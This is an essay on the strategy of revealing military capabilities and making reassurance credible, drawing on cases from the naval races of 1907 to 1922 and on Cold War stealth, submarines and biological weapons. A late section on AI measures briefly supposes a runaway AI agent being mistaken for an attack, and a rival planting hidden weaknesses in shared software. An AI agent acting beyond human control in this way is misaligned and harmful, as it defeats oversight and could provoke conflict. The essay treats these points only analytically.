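Long discusses his research with a coauthor in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). He explains that the risk of giving a rival proof of a capability depends on whether the owner has other ways of doing the same job and how long the rival would need to respond.

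| | Rival can respond quickly | Rival needs years to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

Some invented numbers show how the two conditions combine. Suppose a capability has ten useful years left and is worth 10 a year. If the rival could defeat it in one year and the owner has no substitute, the owner loses nine years at 10, or 90, by revealing it. If the rival would need eight years and other systems could do half the job, the owner loses two years at 5, or 10. A political gain worth 30 would justify revealing the capability in the second case but not in the first.

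In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, and used the intercepts to show that Soviet leaders were lying. Green and Long note that the United States had other ways to listen, and that new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. East German intelligence sources described another American programme, for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. By contrast, the United States kept quiet about this one, because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

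Long thinks a government gains most from revealing a capability in peacetime. In a major war, it will simply use the capabilities it has. In a crisis, a revelation may make the rival back down, but unless the government can make its gain permanent, for example by settling a disputed border, the rival can repair its weaknesses and return two years later.

### Submarines and the mountain

The main Cold War case in this research is the American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking them and had few other ways to get such early warning of a major war. American officials also expected the Soviet Union could respond easily, so they guarded the secret closely. The Soviets learned of the capability anyway from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy. They developed missiles with a much longer range, which let their submarines stay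 close to home, protected by Soviet ships and aircraft.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find these submarines and had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter ones, whatever it learned. Admirals therefore began to discuss the subject openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and convince them that it was too high to climb.

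Long judges the later revelations "fairly effective", but the official's account is better evidence of what the Americans wanted than of what the Soviets did. The most visible Soviet change, the retreat to home waters, began before the publicity. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's research in *Article Review 145*, adds that longer-range missiles let the Soviets follow their old preference for defence. The Soviet navy also kept improving, introducing attack submarines from the mid-1980s that were much quieter than Western navies had expected.

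The case supports a narrower conclusion about timing. When the Soviet Union learned of the American capability in the 1960s, it could still avoid the problem by using a different missile, and it did. By the 1980s it had already used that option, and the remaining one, quieter submarines, was slow and expensive.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

In 1982 the US Air Force asked the research organisation RAND whether revealing hidden capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. Lewis called the idea "deliberate capability revelation" and concluded that in a crisis its benefits would seldom outweigh its drawbacks.

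To show why, Lewis imagined that Britain had a few atomic bombs before the Munich agreement of 1938. If British leaders only hint at a secret weapon, Hitler may not believe them. If they explain the physics, they help German scientists without proving that they have a bomb. If they set one off in a remote place, Hitler may doubt that British aircraft could deliver one. If they drop one on Germany, they start the war they hoped to prevent. Even if Hitler backs down, Germany will build its own bomb, and the postponed war may be far more destructive. In Lewis's view, a new weapon changes the military balance but not the reasons for the conflict.

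Showing a new weapon may also impress the wrong people. Technical staff are the first to understand it, but political leaders decide whether to fight, and they are used to alarming reports from military services that want money. If the leaders do grasp the danger, they may attack before the weapon is ready for use.

Lewis saw more promise in occasional peacetime surprises. Planners who have missed a few American weapons will wonder what else they have missed, and their leaders may become warier of starting a war. This helps deterrence, but not necessarily dissuasion, because planners who fear unknown weapons also have a reason to ask for a larger budget.

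Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more hopeful about crises. The study presents a formal model, built at the think tank CSIS, of an aggressor and a defender who see their competition as zero-sum and are unsure of each other's strength. It finds three situations in which revealing a hidden weapon makes sense:

- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of making a more direct display of force. This works only if the rival has underestimated it and notices the revelation.
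- A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can use the weapon to make the rival reconsider its gamble. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the United States might reveal a new technology and send fewer ships.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can try to repair its reputation. The study expects Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its setbacks in Ukraine.

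The study explains the model in words, but a simple calculation shows the main idea. Suppose a state would gain 100 from winning a war but lose 40 from the fighting, whatever the outcome. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. If it believes the chance is 50% and a rival then reveals a capability that lowers this estimate to 30%, it holds back.

Lewis objects that in the years that follow, the state may find a countermeasure that restores its chance to 50%. It would then have the same reason to attack as before, and the defender would have used up its surprise. Jensen mainly claims that a revelation gives governments time to negotiate, so the two can both be right. The outcome depends on whether the governments use that time to settle anything.

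The third situation also makes revelations less convincing in the other two. If states reveal weapons both when they are strong and when they want to hide weakness, a rival cannot take a revelation as clear evidence of strength. Jensen advises accompanying a revelation with diplomacy, which would help the rival notice the signal, but a bluffing state could do the same.

Evan Montgomery began *Signals of Strength* (2020), a study of capability demonstrations, by observing that scholars had paid far more attention to how states communicate intentions than to how they communicate strength. Rivals find strength hard to judge from outside. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's argument that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded on deck, looked more formidable than better American ships that kept their missiles inside the hull. A display may therefore impress a rival for reasons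 that have little to do with how the weapon would perform.

### Making a rival spend on the wrong things

Mahnken often has a different aim in mind, provoking the rival into a response that costs it more than it gains. A government considering a revelation should ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost it can respond, and how soon the government itself can take the next step. It might even reveal a project that has reached a dead end, so that the rival spends money defending against something that will never exist.

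The standard example is the American B-70, a bomber designed to fly very high and very fast. The Soviet Union responded with two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile. The United States then cancelled the B-70 and switched its bombers to low-altitude attack, against which both Soviet weapons were much less useful. This was luck, since the B-70 had been a genuine programme. The MiG-25 in turn alarmed American officers when they saw it in 1967, and it influenced the design of their next fighter, the F-15.

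In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth, officials removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. The deception was at first meant to mislead Soviet intelligence and later to make the Soviet Union spend money on a response. The Defense Department abandoned it, partly because exposure would have damaged the American reputation for technical superiority.

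That reputation was real. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders thought "the great technical potential of the United States had scored again". But a strategy of this kind works only if the rival keeps competing, since a rival that decides the race is hopeless and gives up wastes no money. A government therefore has to know whether it wants its rival to give up, which calls for a revelation that seems impossible to answer, or to waste money, which calls for one that seems answerable at great cost.

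The same reasoning applies in the other direction. China hid its new weapons for years to avoid a concerted reaction, then began to show them. In 2015 it paraded two missiles designed to threaten American ships and bases. Mahnken notes that such missiles have already made the United States and its allies spend heavily on missile defence, and that the newest ones may lead to another round of heavy spending. China's displays have contributed to American spending, whether or not China intended this.

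### The Washington Naval Conference

The clearest case in which strength led rivals to build less is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922. In 1916 Congress had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, enough to give the United States a fleet at least as strong as Britain's. The war delayed most of them, but by 1921 one was complete and 15 were under construction. The threat came mainly from the size of the American economy. Unlike Dreadnought, which had shown that Britain could build a better battleship, this programme showed that the United States could build more of the best battleships than anyone else.

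Neither rival could easily afford to keep up. Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion in war debts, though it still ordered four very large battlecruisers in October 1921. Japan had adopted a plan for eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its navy was already taking about a third of government spending. Both countries could copy American designs, and Britain could probably improve on them, but a better design would not help either country pay for enough ships.

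At first both rivals responded by building, so American strength alone had not discouraged them. On 12 November 1921, at the opening of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes unexpectedly offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, including the 15 under construction, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. He also proposed that nobody start another for ten years. The treaty signed the following February allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of such ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

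Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet with 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, overruled the hardliners because he thought Japan could not win a building race or pay for a war against the United States. A hypothetical example shows how he could have reached that conclusion even if he doubted that the Americans would finish their programme.

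Suppose the United States has 20 ships and Japan has 10, and Japan can afford two more a year. The United States will add five a year if Congress pays, and two if it does not. The table shows Japan's strength as a share of America's after five years.

| | Congress pays | Congress refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Japan builds | 44% | 67% |
| Japan stops on its own | 22% | 33% |
| Both accept the treaty | 60% | 60% |

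Without a treaty, Japan always does better by building, however strong the United States looks. A treaty lets it have a fleet 60% the size of the American one without paying for new ships, and the threat of American building makes that offer attractive. If Japan cares only about the ratio, it should accept when it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that Congress will pay for the American ships. If it also values the money saved, it should accept at lower odds.

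Hughes was offering to give up ships that Congress might never have finished. In 1921 both houses had voted almost unanimously to ask the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan, which suggests they had little enthusiasm for a race. The American delegation also had an advantage that most governments lack. Its codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept a 60% ratio if it had to.

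Besides the agreed ratio, Japan kept the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam. Without better bases, the American fleet would have found it hard to fight near Japan, so a Japanese fleet 60% as large could still be superior in Japanese waters. The American promise reduced what Japan stood to lose by holding back, a factor Jervis considered central to the security dilemma.

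The navies held back only where the treaty restricted them. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and in the 1920s all three navies built cruisers of the maximum size. Governments agreed in London in 1930 to limit cruiser fleets as well, but opponents of the system were gaining influence in the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The agreement had stopped the battleship race for well over a decade, but it did not end the rivalry over China and the Pacific.

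### Stealth and precision strike

In the 1970s the United States began developing aircraft that radar could barely detect, and weapons that could hit individual targets far behind the front line. This work became public in stages. The American press began reporting on stealth research in 1975. In August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", partly to deflect criticism of the government for canceling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service secretly in 1983. The Defense Department unveiled it in November 1988 and displayed the B-2 bomber 12 days later.

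The new stealth aircraft threatened Soviet air defences, which took about 15% of the country's military budget and relied mostly on radar. Dreadnought had made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, but the large stock of equipment that stealth could make obsolete was Soviet.

American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could not soon copy or counter stealth. In a 1984 report, the CIA judged that any Soviet stealth programme was at a very early stage and would probably not put an aircraft into service before the 1990s. In a wider estimate in 1985, American intelligence expected Soviet defences to remain vulnerable for at least another decade. In Green and Long's terms, the slow response expected from the Soviet Union made stealth a good candidate for revelation.

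According to Mahnken, after the F-117 entered service the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. At that rate the budget grows by 47% in five years. If air defence started at 15% of military spending and the total stayed the same, its share would reach 22%, and other military spending would have to shrink by about 8%. If the government instead raised total military spending by 7%, it could pay for the increase without cutting anything else. Only cuts to other military spending would have reduced the Soviet ability to attack, and we can't tell from the rise in the air-defence budget alone whether those cuts happened.

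Stealth may also explain only part of that rise. The F-117 was secret for its first five years of service, though the Soviets knew about the wider stealth programme. The United States was also deploying cruise missiles and a revived B-1 in those years, and both gave the Soviets reasons to improve their radars.

Imitation is easier to see than restraint. The Soviet Tu-160 bomber resembled the American B-1, which had influenced its development. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, thought accurate long-range weapons were revolutionizing warfare and wanted Soviet forces to have them too. But he also told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. The American lead had convinced him that the Soviet Union was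 falling behind, and he first responded by asking for more resources.

The lead also frightened Soviet leaders. From 1981 the KGB ran an operation to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The main worries were American nuclear missiles, especially the accurate Pershing II, due in West Germany in late 1983, but an aircraft built to evade radar would have added to them. Fearing a first strike that would kill its leaders, the Soviet Union also built Perimetr, a partly automatic system for launching its missiles if that happened. Perimetr was itself dangerous, and because the Soviet Union kept it secret at first, it could not deter an attack. Lewis thought it might never be wise to reveal an ability to destroy the Soviet leadership, however serious the crisis.

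Soviet restraint came later, under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline and the rising cost of keeping up with the West pushed the Soviet Union towards retreat. Matching American technology was part of that cost. Other scholars give more weight to Gorbachev's ideas and to the advisers who persuaded him that the West was unlikely to attack.

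The timing makes it hard to credit American technology alone for Soviet restraint. The United States was already well ahead in stealth and precision weapons in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders responded with more air defence, attempts at imitation and preparations for a surprise attack. The Geneva arms talks had broken down in November 1983, so they also had no agreement to limit the danger. By 1987 the American lead was at least as large, but Gorbachev believed that the Soviet Union could be safe with fewer weapons, and the United States was willing to give up some of its own in return, though not stealth aircraft.

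## What makes reassurance believable when it comes with a display of strength

A state that wants its strength to make a rival hold back may also need to offer reassurance, as Gorbachev's change of course suggests. Reassurance means words or acts meant to convince the rival that, if it holds back, the state will not use that strength against it.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that every threat depends on a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if stopping is safe. Schelling thought this promise was easiest to believe in deterrence, because the side making the threat is already leaving the other alone. If it instead demands that a rival move back a mile, the rival has to wonder whether it will then demand a second mile. Dissuasion asks a rival only to refrain from building, but it raises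 a similar doubt, because a rival that complies will be weaker in ten years, when it learns whether the promise will be kept.

### Why strength makes the promise harder to believe

A threatened state has to compare the danger of resisting with the danger of complying. Suppose punishment would do it 100 units of harm and compliance would do it 30. The state sees a 60% chance of punishment if it resists and a 10% chance if it complies. Complying reduces the expected harm from punishment by 50 units, which is more than the 30 units that compliance causes, so the state should comply. Now suppose the other side displays a new weapon, and the chances rise to 90% and 65%. Complying now reduces the expected harm by only 25 units, so the state should resist, although it believes the threat more than before.

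Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and uses it to explain why strong states get their way only about a third of the time. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite the Korean War as an example. By one political scientist's account, once American troops had crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong thought war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed its promises of restraint. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after obtaining assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow. The United States joined a war against his government in 2011, which gives other rulers a reason to doubt similar promises.

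Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of power in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents advised their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to put pressure on US forces if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement to divide other islands with Vietnam or had gone back to demand more.

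| | Effect of China being stronger | Effect of China having kept its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | None |
| Belief in China's promise (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese strength made the promise less believable, but it made the threat more believable by about twice as much, so on balance respondents became less willing to resist. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for that belief to grow. The effect could easily reverse if a rival is already convinced that a state can and will hurt it, because a further display then adds little to the threat and may only weaken the promise.

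Keeping the agreement with Vietnam made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat. This is encouraging for a strong state that worries about looking weak, but keeping an agreement is different from making a concession. The effects were also modest, and the respondents were ordinary citizens considering one hypothetical scenario.

A strong state does not always have to make its promise explicit. Kydd and McManus argue in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

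### What a gesture has to cost

A hostile state can make promises too. To change a suspicious rival's mind, a peaceful state needs a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would find too expensive to copy. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 40% likely to be peaceful, and the rival makes a gesture that any peaceful state would make. If a hostile state would copy it a quarter of the time, Bayes' rule gives

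0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 73%

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state displaying its strength is peaceful. If every peaceful state would also make a reassuring gesture, but only one in four hostile states would, seeing the gesture should raise the rival's estimate to 73%. If nine in ten hostile states would make it, the estimate should rise only to about 43%. The gesture must also be one that peaceful states dare to make. If fear stops half of them, the 73% falls to 57%.

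Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that a gesture can show a state is peaceful, because they think any gesture risky enough to deter a hostile state from making it would also deter a peaceful one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd answered them in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

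*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses a two-round version of Kydd's model. In each round, two states each choose to hold back or arm. If both arm, each gets 0. A state that holds back alone loses 1. A peaceful state gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if it arms alone, and for a hostile state these two values are reversed. The model multiplies first-round payoffs by α, the weight of the first round relative to the second. Trust, t, is the probability that the other side is peaceful.

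A hostile state can fake good intentions by holding back in the first round and arming in the second. Faking costs it α whatever the other side does. In return it gets 2 if the other side is peaceful and lowers its guard, or 2t on average. It will therefore not bother to fake if

α > 2t

A peaceful state that holds back can also expect 2t from the second round, in its case from mutual restraint. But it risks less in the first round, because it loses α only if the other side is hostile and gains α if the other side is peaceful. Its average cost is α(1 − 2t), so it will hold back if

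α(1 − 2t) < 2t

Only peaceful states hold back when α lies between these two limits.

| Trust | Smallest step a hostile state won't fake | Largest step a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Kydd's answer to the offensive realists is that some concession will work, however low trust is. But when trust is at 10%, the range of concessions that work is so narrow that a government would need to know almost exactly how much its rival values the one it offers.

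Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play this game for money. The gestures worked as Kydd predicted. Fewer than 60% of the smallest gestures came from peaceful players, compared with nearly 85% of the largest. Pairs of peaceful players ended up cooperating most often when the first step was medium-sized, but even then only a little over 40% of the time. When trust started at one third, these pairs failed to cooperate in 60% to 80% of cases, although the model implied that a well-chosen step would nearly always succeed.

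Much of the failure came from excessive caution. In situations where a peaceful player should have held back, 43% armed. With high trust and a middling first step, for example, holding back earned an average of $0.91 and arming $0.65. Players who armed in these situations guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is irrational but common. Officials may reason better than students, but they also have more to lose, so a government should probably expect its gestures to persuade less than the payoffs alone would suggest.

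### Small steps and large ones

Kydd's model has one preliminary step. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a series of them, which he called "an arms race in reverse". Under Osgood's rules, quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should announce each step publicly before taking it, invite some response from the other side, and take more risk only as the other side reciprocates. The steps should cover science, trade and culture as well as arms, and should be unpredictable to the other side. The state should continue for a considerable time even without an immediate response. According to the Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to show that something had changed.

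If a hostile state would copy each step half the time, deciding independently each time, three steps would raise trust from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. A patient enemy would instead copy every step that required little sacrifice and stop at the first that required a lot. A long series of small gestures would therefore prove very little, which is why Osgood's steps had to grow.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, give partly contrary advice. They studied three unilateral steps by the United States and the Soviet Union, and recommend measures that require sacrifice, are hard to reverse, and are discussed privately before any public announcement. One of their cases is Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in August 1985. He proposed a halt to President Ronald Reagan in a letter that June and publicly declared one in July. American officials dismissed it as propaganda.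 It was easy to reverse and hard to verify, and some officials believed that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and so was giving up nothing.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush sent someone to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing on television cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev responded at once with cuts of his own. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether the private approach, the size of the cuts or the good relations between the two men mattered most. By 1991 the two governments already trusted each other far more than they had in 1985, so the comparison is a poor test of either kind of advice.

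A step that can be undone is safer to take, but less convincing for the same reason. Osgood's advice therefore suits the start of a series, when neither side would risk much, while Bidgood and Revill's suits the later steps.

### When restraint is worth the risk

A state that holds back risks that a hostile rival will take whatever it gives up and offer nothing back. But Charles Glaser argues, in Yoder and Haynes's summary, that competing is also a gamble, because it guarantees a spiral with a rival that may be peaceful. Restraint makes most sense when a state can survive being wrong about its rival. In a single round, if strong defences cut the loss from being the only one to hold back from 1 to 0.2, a peaceful state needs to be only about 17% confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 50%.

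A strong state can therefore risk more restraint than a weak one. But a hostile strong state can also risk faking more restraint, since it has less to fear if the rival arms, so a strong state has to give up more than a weak one to be equally believable. With trust at 40%, for example, cutting the stronger side's loss to 0.2 raises the smallest step it wouldn't fake if hostile from 0.8 to about 1.5.

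President Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons illustrates both sides of the argument. His advisers thought these weapons had little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, so giving them up was safe but was also weak evidence of goodwill. From 1971 the United States openly destroyed its stocks, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to a converted facility. A Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Nixon's decision helped bring about an international ban, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly violated on a huge scale. The Soviet Union had exploited American restraint, but this did little harm to American security because the United States had kept its nuclear weapons.

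### Measures proposed for AI

The table applies the same test to five measures that a country or company with a lead in AI might offer a rival.

| Measure | What it costs | Would a hostile actor fake it? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on development | Part of the lead | Only if it could hide a violation | Details of data centres and models |
| Shared safety research | Staff time and some secrecy | Easily | Methods that may also improve a rival's models |
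| Defensive access for rivals | Flaws it could have used in an attack | Partly, by keeping the best ones back | What its models can find |
| Advance notice of new capabilities | Surprise | Usually | Timing, and proof that the thing can be done |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Little, until it reports its own | Easily, until then | Weaknesses in its safeguards |

Shared safety research is the best studied of these. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that it can speed up AI progress in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them safer but also more useful. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involves secrets. Bucknall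 and colleagues think common protocols and research on verification may suit rivals better.

One example of successful sharing dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But even an aggressive American government would have wanted to prevent an accidental Soviet launch, so the offer was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Sharing the designs was still worthwhile, and so is sharing much safety research, but a government should not expect a joint paper on AI safety to reassure a rival's military.

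Defensive access is more convincing because it gives up a means of attack. In the earlier example, a Chinese bank's software contained 40 flaws that no American partner would look for. An intelligence agency planning to break into the bank would lose possible ways in by reporting them. But it could report 35 and keep the five most useful, and the bank could not tell. A leader worried about giving too much away could share the flaws and repairs but not the model that found them. The rival might still use what it learned against organisations that had not yet installed the repairs.

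Advance notice and incident channels require so little sacrifice that even a hostile government would gladly agree to both. They are useful mainly for preventing misunderstandings, such as one side mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could become better evidence of intentions if either side used it to report an embarrassing failure of its own. Reporting the other side's failures would not provide such evidence, because it requires no sacrifice.

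Private companies own most of the leading models, which complicates all five measures. If a company offers a rival country access to its models, the company's government can withdraw that access, as the American order of June 2026 showed. A government that promises restraint has to control companies that compete with one another. A rival therefore has reason to discount a promise from either the company or the government unless it binds both.

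### Whether anyone can see that a rival has held back

Limits on AI would be the most convincing reassurance if a rival could check them. But AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and a laboratory that has paused looks much like one working in secret. If a hostile state would always sign an agreement and then cheat, a signature alone doesn't show that a state has peaceful intentions.

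Imperfect inspections can still help. Suppose that every state signs, every hostile state cheats, and inspectors catch three quarters of the cheats. A clean inspection then raises trust from 40% to 73%, as much as a gesture that a hostile state would copy a quarter of the time. If inspectors catch only a tenth, trust rises to 43%. Whether limits on AI can reassure anyone therefore depends largely on how often inspectors would find a violation.

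Large data centres and shipments of advanced chips are the obvious things to inspect because they are easier to observe than software. But a more efficient method can produce the same model with fewer chips, as DeepSeek's engineers showed, so a limit on chips would restrict less each year. Inspection also exposes secrets, though rivals have found ways to reduce this. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues describe, countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, and the country being observed may first check that the aircraft carries only the agreed sensors. An equivalent for AI would let inspectors confirm how much computing power a laboratory was using without letting them copy its models.

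A leader can also choose acts that the rival can observe. Chinese engineers can check whether a reported flaw is real and whether the repair works, even if they can't tell what an American laboratory has decided not to build. A state that wants credit for holding back can help others verify it, as the United States did when it opened a former biological weapons facility to a Soviet visitor. Bidgood and Revill advise states to show publicly that they have kept a promise, even if the rival does not reciprocate or believe them. The Soviet military seems to have remained unconvinced, but Soviet diplomats moved towards the American position within about a year.

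## What happened when governments paired strength with reassurance, 1907 to 1963

Leading powers made reassuring offers to their rivals long before anyone had a theory of costly signals. Between 1907 and 1963, Britain made several to Germany and the United States made several to the Soviet Union, while also displaying or building up their own strength. Only President John F. Kennedy's 1963 initiative produced a treaty that restricted weapons, and it restricted only how the two sides tested them.

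### Britain's smaller programme and the Hague Conference

In July 1906, while workers were still finishing Dreadnought, Edmund Robertson, a junior minister at the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain would start three large ships that year instead of four. Together with cuts in destroyers and submarines, this would lower the cost of the year's new ships from £9.3 million to £6.8 million. The next year Britain would start only two large ships, and add a third if the peace conference due to meet at The Hague failed to limit arms. Robertson also assured members that the navy's strength was "overwhelming" and that British supremacy was safe. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906), Arthur Lee, a Conservative, replied that influential people abroad already suspected Britain of trying to restrict the growth of its rivals.

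In a magazine article in March 1907, the British prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, argued that other countries recognised British naval power as "non-aggressive" and would not see it as an obstacle to limiting arms. That month his naval minister, Lord Tweedmouth, said that Britain would keep a fleet as strong as the next two fleets combined, and that any powers that refused to reduce their arms would be responsible for further increases (*The Hague Conference*, a press report from London).

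On 30 April the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, announced that Germany would not join any discussion of limits at The Hague. He said Germany could not be put under even moral pressure. The Spectator (1907), a British weekly, regretted this but thought Germany had a case, because Campbell-Bannerman was offering to "stereotype the existing state of affairs", so that everyone would spend less and Britain would stay in control. Germany therefore had to choose between giving up its ambitions and looking like an enemy of peace. The Spectator thought the proposal would have aroused less suspicion coming from the United States or a small country.

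The offer was weak evidence of British intentions because Britain gave up so little by making it. Building three ships instead of four saved money, and the Admiralty believed the reduction was safe. Even if Britain had been determined to dominate the seas forever, it would have been just as willing to freeze the two fleets at their current sizes.

*The Second Hague Peace Conference* (Keefer, 2016) gives some support to German suspicions. In talks on sea mines, bombing from the air and armed merchant ships, the Foreign Office used humanitarian arguments as cover for British strategic interests. On the main question, Britain offered to exchange naval building plans every year with any willing power, but the conference only urged governments to study the problem. An exchange might have been useful, since the British naval scare of 1909 began with reports of secret German orders. By then Germany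 had already increased its programme.

### The Haldane mission and the naval holiday

In February 1912 Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to talk to the Kaiser, Tirpitz and the new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. In *Doomed to failure*, Röhl (2014) traces the German side of the initiative to Albert Ballin, a shipping magnate. Britain was willing to offer a political agreement if Germany built warships more slowly. Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. That promise would have been credible reassurance, but it could have left France to face Germany without British help, and the British government would not give it.

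Tirpitz wanted to build three dreadnoughts a year instead of the two then planned. Bethmann Hollweg and the German ambassador in London warned against it, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, but on 22 March the government announced a new increase in the fleet.

Four days earlier Winston Churchill, now in charge of the British navy, had publicly made Germany both a threat and an offer. For every large ship Germany added to its programme, Britain would build two. But if Germany took a "naval holiday" in 1913 and dropped its three planned ships, Britain would drop five. He repeated the idea twice in 1913, offering to cancel four British ships if Germany cancelled two. By his figures this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

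According to the naval historian John Maurer, Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17 (Maurer (2014)), so Germany had 59% as many new ships as Britain. If Britain then added five and Germany three, as planned, the ratio would still be 59%. If Germany built one more and Britain answered with two, it would be 58%. On numbers alone, the building holiday Churchill offered would have saved Germany a great deal of money without weakening it relative to Britain, provided that Britain would otherwise match its building. Germany had a reason to refuse if it expected Britain to tire of the expense. British critics complained that Churchill encouraged this hope by repeating the offer after Germany had turned it down.

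German leaders also had reasons for opposing a pause in shipbuilding that had little to do with ratios. They wanted a political understanding before any limit on ships. Tirpitz feared that a pause would appeal to the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had become the largest party in 1912, and to treasury officials who already wanted to cut his budget. It might also have put shipyard workers out of work. The Kaiser took the proposal as a personal insult and boasted that when the English touched German armaments, "they bite on granite".

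They also suspected that Churchill had a hidden motive, and he did. Many Liberals in his party hated spending money on battleships, and a German refusal would help him persuade them to pay. Maurer nevertheless thinks he was sincere. In 1914 Churchill wanted to go to Kiel to discuss the holiday, limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections of shipyards, but the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stopped him. Churchill had also written privately that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". His building programme served both purposes, so German officials could not tell from it which he preferred.

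Britain's threat may have worked better than its offer. Seligmann (2024) reports in *Britannia Victorious?* that the British naval attaché in Berlin thought Britain's evident resolve had finally discredited the supporters of a larger German fleet. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz had concluded that more ships would only help Churchill to stay ahead, though the Kaiser still wanted them.

### The Baruch Plan and the Bikini tests

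On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would run all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. American officials had left enforcement out of their draft to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

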